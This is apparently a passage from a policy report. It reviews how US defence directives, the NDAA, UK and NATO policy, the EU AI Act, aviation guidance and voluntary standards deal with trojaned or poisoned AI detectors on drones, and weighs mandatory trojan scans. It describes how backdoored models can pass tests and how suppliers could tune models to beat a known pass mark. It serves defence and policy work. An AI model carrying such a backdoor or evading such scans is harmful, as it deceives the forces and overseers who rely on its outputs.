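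For weapons, the directive requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests that give enough confidence that the system works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the possible causes of failure. AI in weapons must also withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

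The directive's wording easily covers a trojan planted at a supplier, so a test plan that ignored trojans would be hard to defend. But the directive doesn't mention poisoned data or inspecting the weights, and it leaves the choice of tests to the department's testing offices. A team could fly the drone over hundreds of realistic targets, none carrying the attacker's trigger, and believe it had complied.

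The directive is stronger on updates. After the first operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification and testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. New weights are plainly such a change, but under the word "appropriate" a team could repeat only the accuracy test.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include systems that defend a manned base against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. A detector retrained on new images, with the same design and the same job, might well not need a new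 review, although every weight could be new. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review but still need the tests.

Testers must also confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement helps a unit that finds a trojan and needs a replacement quickly, but it encourages frequent retraining, and each round produces weights that nobody has scanned.

A newer version may have replaced this text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. There seem to be no later news reports of a new version, so a buyer should ask the department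 which version is in force.

The memorandum also imposes its own duties on AI used across the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies, including AI in surveillance drones. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, this rules out trojans, because anyone who knows the mark that hides trucks can degrade the detector at will. A hostile supplier will readily sign a contract clause, and although the buyer can enforce it once a trojan is found, the clause doesn't help the buyer find one.

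The clause on unapproved changes is more useful in daily practice. A supplier that pushes new weights to a fleet without telling the buyer would violate it, and the buyer can detect the change by comparing hashes.

The memorandum also requires testing but doesn't specify the tests. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for review, including methods for "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". Those methods could include a trojan scan. They may also be partly classified, so a supplier without clearance could have to pass a test it has never seen. That would inconvenience honest suppliers, but it would also make it harder to prepare a trojaned model to pass.

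### Security rules for US defence AI

A surveillance drone that the weapons directive does not cover still needs permission to operate, because it is a computer system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies to every AI system that the department runs or that a contractor runs for it. The guide describes itself as "tailoring guidance and best practices". System owners choose which security controls suit their system and record departures from the standard set in a security plan. An official then assesses the risks and decides whether to authorise the system.

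That official could refuse a drone whose detector nobody has scanned for trojans, but the guide doesn't require him to. The guide relies heavily on ATLAS for its threats. ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and it includes poisoned training data and manipulated models, so an assessor who works through it will at least come across trojans. The guide isn't retroactive, but it recommends that owners of older systems apply it, where feasible, when they make updates. It also calls for its use in annual reviews.

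Advice like this can become compulsory when another rule refers to it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 allows developers of the department's proprietary software to use only AI tools that meet the guide's requirements and have formal approval. Developers must also record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they used to generate or test software. The instruction concerns AI that writes code, so it doesn't cover object detectors, but a drone buyer could copy its record-keeping clause into a contract.

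Congress has gone further, at least in law. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, was enacted for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, summarises two of the act's sections. Section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy that addresses threats such as model tampering and sets standards for testing and auditing the integrity of AI systems. Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards against insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, among other risks. The framework must also include continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures (Apollo Research, 2025).

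These are the only US defence provisions described here that explicitly address both poisoned data and tampered models. They give drone suppliers a good idea of what is coming but do not yet set a new test for them to pass. The policy under section 1512 governs the department itself and was due within 180 days, as GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* notes, which means by mid-June 2026. Section 1513 will reach suppliers through the department's purchasing rules and through CMMC, the scheme under which defence contractors demonstrate their cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. The department must write the framework before that can happen.

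It is also uncertain whether the framework will include a trojan scan. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in the AGORA archive of AI laws, describes a duty to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, writes that the framework must also account for the risk of slowing progress. The department could decide that a scan costs too much for a small drone and makes sense only for a system that many units depend on.

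Two other sections matter less for a single detector. Section 1533 requires an assessment of the department's major AI systems by 2028, but a detector on a small drone may not count as major (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*). Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025).

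Congress had not finished the act for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had not taken up its own. Both versions expire if Congress doesn't pass a final text before 3 January 2027. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would set requirements for how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. It is still a proposal, but one of its two sponsors, Jack Reed, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control in January.

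### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence has its own directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, version 1.1 of which dates from 13 November 2024. The directive sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a website for professional development in the Australian Army. It binds the ministry's own teams, so a supplier has to follow it only as far as the contract requires. A named human supervisor can't replace a scan, because nothing prompts that person to look for a truck the detector has missed.

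NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in October 2021, bind member governments politically but place no direct duty on suppliers. The reliability principle commits members to testing and assurance throughout a system's life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. In early 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. The alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 also calls for a shared network for testing AI.

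A certificate of this kind would not replace a trojan scan, because a supplier could correctly document a detector's purpose, data and chain of responsibility and still deliver one built on a poisoned public model. If the testing network includes trojan scans, it could be valuable to smaller members, because reference models for an aerial detector take months of computing and several armies that buy the same design could share one set.

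### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 deals with the threat more directly than any of the military rules. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning"). Model poisoning includes planting a trojan in a public parent network.

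The article is binding law, but it doesn't require a test of the finished weights. A supplier might comply by checking where its data came from, scanning the parent model, or taking another measure it can justify. For most high-risk uses, the supplier also assesses its own compliance. Self-assessment works tolerably well if someone poisoned a public dataset without the supplier's knowledge, but it offers little protection if the supplier planted the trojan.

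When the act involves an independent assessor, as it can for systems that identify people by their faces, the assessor may demand the trained model and its weights only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. Until then, the assessor can't use trigger inversion or weight analysis.

An update requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". Roughly, this means a change that the supplier didn't foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance don't count. A fleet that retrains every month under such a plan could replace all its weights many times without a new assessment.

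Much of this won't apply to the drones considered here, because the act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. That excludes an army's detector, but the act may cover the same detector when it is sold to a police force. Even then, Article 15 applies only if the use is on the act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that detects people for border control, but doesn't obviously include a detector that finds only trucks. Article 15 could therefore apply to a border agency's people detector but not to its truck detector.

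The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and suppliers would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance meant. A buyer signing a contract in 2026 can still require early compliance with Article 15, but should specify which tests that includes.

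### Machine learning in civil aviation

Drones are also aircraft, and the AI Act mostly leaves the details for aircraft to aviation law. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In the process EASA calls learning assurance, a developer checks the training data, the trained model, and then the model again after converting it for the onboard hardware. This last check is closer to a test of the deployed artefact than anything the other rules require.

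The checks compare the model's performance with its specification, which a trojaned detector can meet. But EASA expects developers to identify AI-specific security risks that could affect safety, and a thorough developer would include trojans.

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications and took comments until February 2026. A second proposal is meant to apply them to particular fields of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aerospace industry, are preparing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its first edition concentrates on models whose training ends before installation, so drones that learn in the field would need other guidance.

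For a security buyer, the larger gap is that the EU's basic aviation regulation doesn't cover aircraft on military, customs, police or border-control duty, though a member state can choose to apply it to some of the non-military ones. A company that inspects power lines may therefore face stricter aviation rules on machine learning than a border agency flying the same model of drone.

### Voluntary standards and official advice

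A buyer not covered by any of these laws can still draw on voluntary standards. The European standards body ETSI has published a security baseline for AI, EN 304 223, which grew out of a British code of practice. It warns that public training data may be poisoned and that developers are likely to discover this only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires developers to record where the data came from and how they used it. It also requires them to test models for security before release, and to treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

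This handles updates better than the AI Act does, and a buyer can make it binding by adding one line to a contract. That line should define "major", because a change to ten neurons would seem minor if measured by the number of weights changed. A safer definition would count any change to the model file's hash as major.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on the data used in AI systems. For the model testing stage, the version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends "adversarial testing, and formal verification when appropriate and possible". The recommendation of formal verification means very little for a drone, because researchers have completed such proofs mainly for tiny networks. Adversarial testing could include a trojan scan, but a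 developer could also claim to have done it after only pasting a few odd patches onto test images.

The advice on data is more concrete. It recommends checking the origin of data at collection, as ExecutiveGov reports, and it separates deliberate poisoning from "data drift", in which the images a system receives gradually stop resembling those it learned from. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) points out that drift can hide early signs of failure. A crew used to its detector missing more trucks every winter may not notice when some of the misses have another cause, such as poisoning.

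AI supply chain guidance from the NSA and its allies treats training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as six separate sources of risk, according to TechInformed's *NSA and Allies Issue AI Supply Chain Risk Guidance*. A buyer can use this list to check whether two detectors share a parent model or a compiler. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI Annotated Outline* (2026) is an early step towards a set of security controls for AI that makes predictions. The finished set could spare buyers from drafting their own.

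The table gives the position in December 2026 for the rules that deal most directly with security:

| Rule | Binding? | Poisoned data or tampered models | Test of delivered weights | New check after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | Only in general terms | System tests, no weight scan specified | Yes, of an "appropriate" kind |
| US defence AI security guide | No, but each system needs authorisation | Through the ATLAS catalogue | Left to the system owner | Recommended |
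| Section 1513 | Suppliers only once purchasing rules include it | Both | Undecided | Continuous monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028, with military uses excluded | Both | Not specified | After a "substantial modification" |
| ETSI baseline | No | Both | Security tests before release | After a major update |
| Joint data advice of 2025 | No | Mainly poisoned data | Adversarial testing | Continuous risk assessment |

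### Should a trojan scan be mandatory?

Few people have argued specifically for or against compulsory trojan scans, so the arguments on both sides must be inferred from what officials, researchers and campaigners have written about testing AI in general.

The TrojAI programme comes closest to calling for a testing requirement. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or a certification body to test models rigorously before deployment in critical systems, but they don't propose a law. A red team attacks a system as an opponent would, and an army could run one itself and keep its methods secret. A certification body would serve many buyers, who could share the cost of reference models. It would also examine enough detectors to notice if three suppliers had used the same poisoned parent model.

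Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that binding conditions in procurement contracts give suppliers an economic reason to build security in from the start and set a minimum level of protection against threats such as poisoned training data. This seems right for trojans in particular, because buyers can see a model's accuracy in a sales demonstration but not whether it contains a trojan. A supplier who pays for scanning therefore gains no advantage over one who doesn't, unless every bidder is required to scan.

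Dependence on outside companies strengthens the case for a compulsory scan. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the US Army's use of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses drone footage and satellite images. The article reports warnings from AI and safety engineers that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit in military systems, and argues that outsourcing leaves the military with less of the expertise it needs to understand such risks. A compulsory scan would force the military to keep some of that expertise.

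The strongest opposing pressure is for speed. NSPM-11 says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memorandum concerns equipment for stopping hostile drones and doesn't mention trojans, but the same reasoning applies to trojan testing, because a unit has to do without a system while testing delays it.

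False alarms are a stronger reason to object to mandatory scanning than computing time, which is about seven minutes per model for ODSCAN. If a fleet has six artefacts to approve and the scanner flags 5% of clean models, a release with no trojan in it would still raise at least one alarm 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6), assuming independent errors. Monthly updates would mean 72 scans a year and, on average, 3.6 false alarms. If each takes a week to investigate, the buyer loses nearly a month of an analyst's time annually, and some of the updates arrive late. An army can accept this for a fleet of 500 drones, but a town's police force with two drones probably can't, so for such buyers a shared certification body makes more sense than requiring each of them to scan.

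A second objection is that a compulsory scan would create false confidence. Officials could treat a pass as proof that a detector is safe, stop checking footage in which it draws no boxes, and stop funding the second detector. TrojAI's own findings support this objection. Reese and colleagues report that a technique developed for images often fails on language, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme's language-model round nonetheless produced perfect scores, perhaps because its triggers were simpler. A law requiring scans of every kind of AI would in some cases mandate a test that hardly works.

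The lack of an agreed pass mark is a harder problem. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares AI with arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its neutron signature. Nothing comparable exists for model weights. The article is about treaties between states, but a purchasing office faces a similar problem. If it sets the limit at an anomaly index of 2, it has to explain why 1.9 is acceptable, using error rates measured on other people's models.

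A legal pass mark would also have to be public, or at least known to every bidder, and a hostile supplier could then adjust its model until it passed. Secrecy would protect the scan but would be unfair to an honest supplier, who may lose a contract because of a test it can neither see nor challenge. This dilemma is probably the strongest argument against fixing a threshold in law, though it is a much weaker argument against requiring a scan.

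A rule could require a scan without setting a pass mark or issuing a certificate. The supplier would hand over the full-precision weights and the compiled files. A government laboratory would run scanners it chose and report the results with the scanners' error rates on similar detectors. The official who authorises the drone would have to record his interpretation of the results. An alarm would lead to a closer examination and, if the supplier disputed it, a review by a second laboratory. The government laboratory would need enough aerial reference models to know its own error rates, and someone would have to pay for that before the first drone arrived.

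Any such rule would also have to specify which changes require the drone to be tested again in the laboratory. Hegseth's memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the official release *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. That is sensible for ordinary equipment, but an official in a hurry could decide that a retrained neural network detector with the same name, the same design and slightly better accuracy is the same system. A trojan added during the retraining would then reach the fleet without another review.
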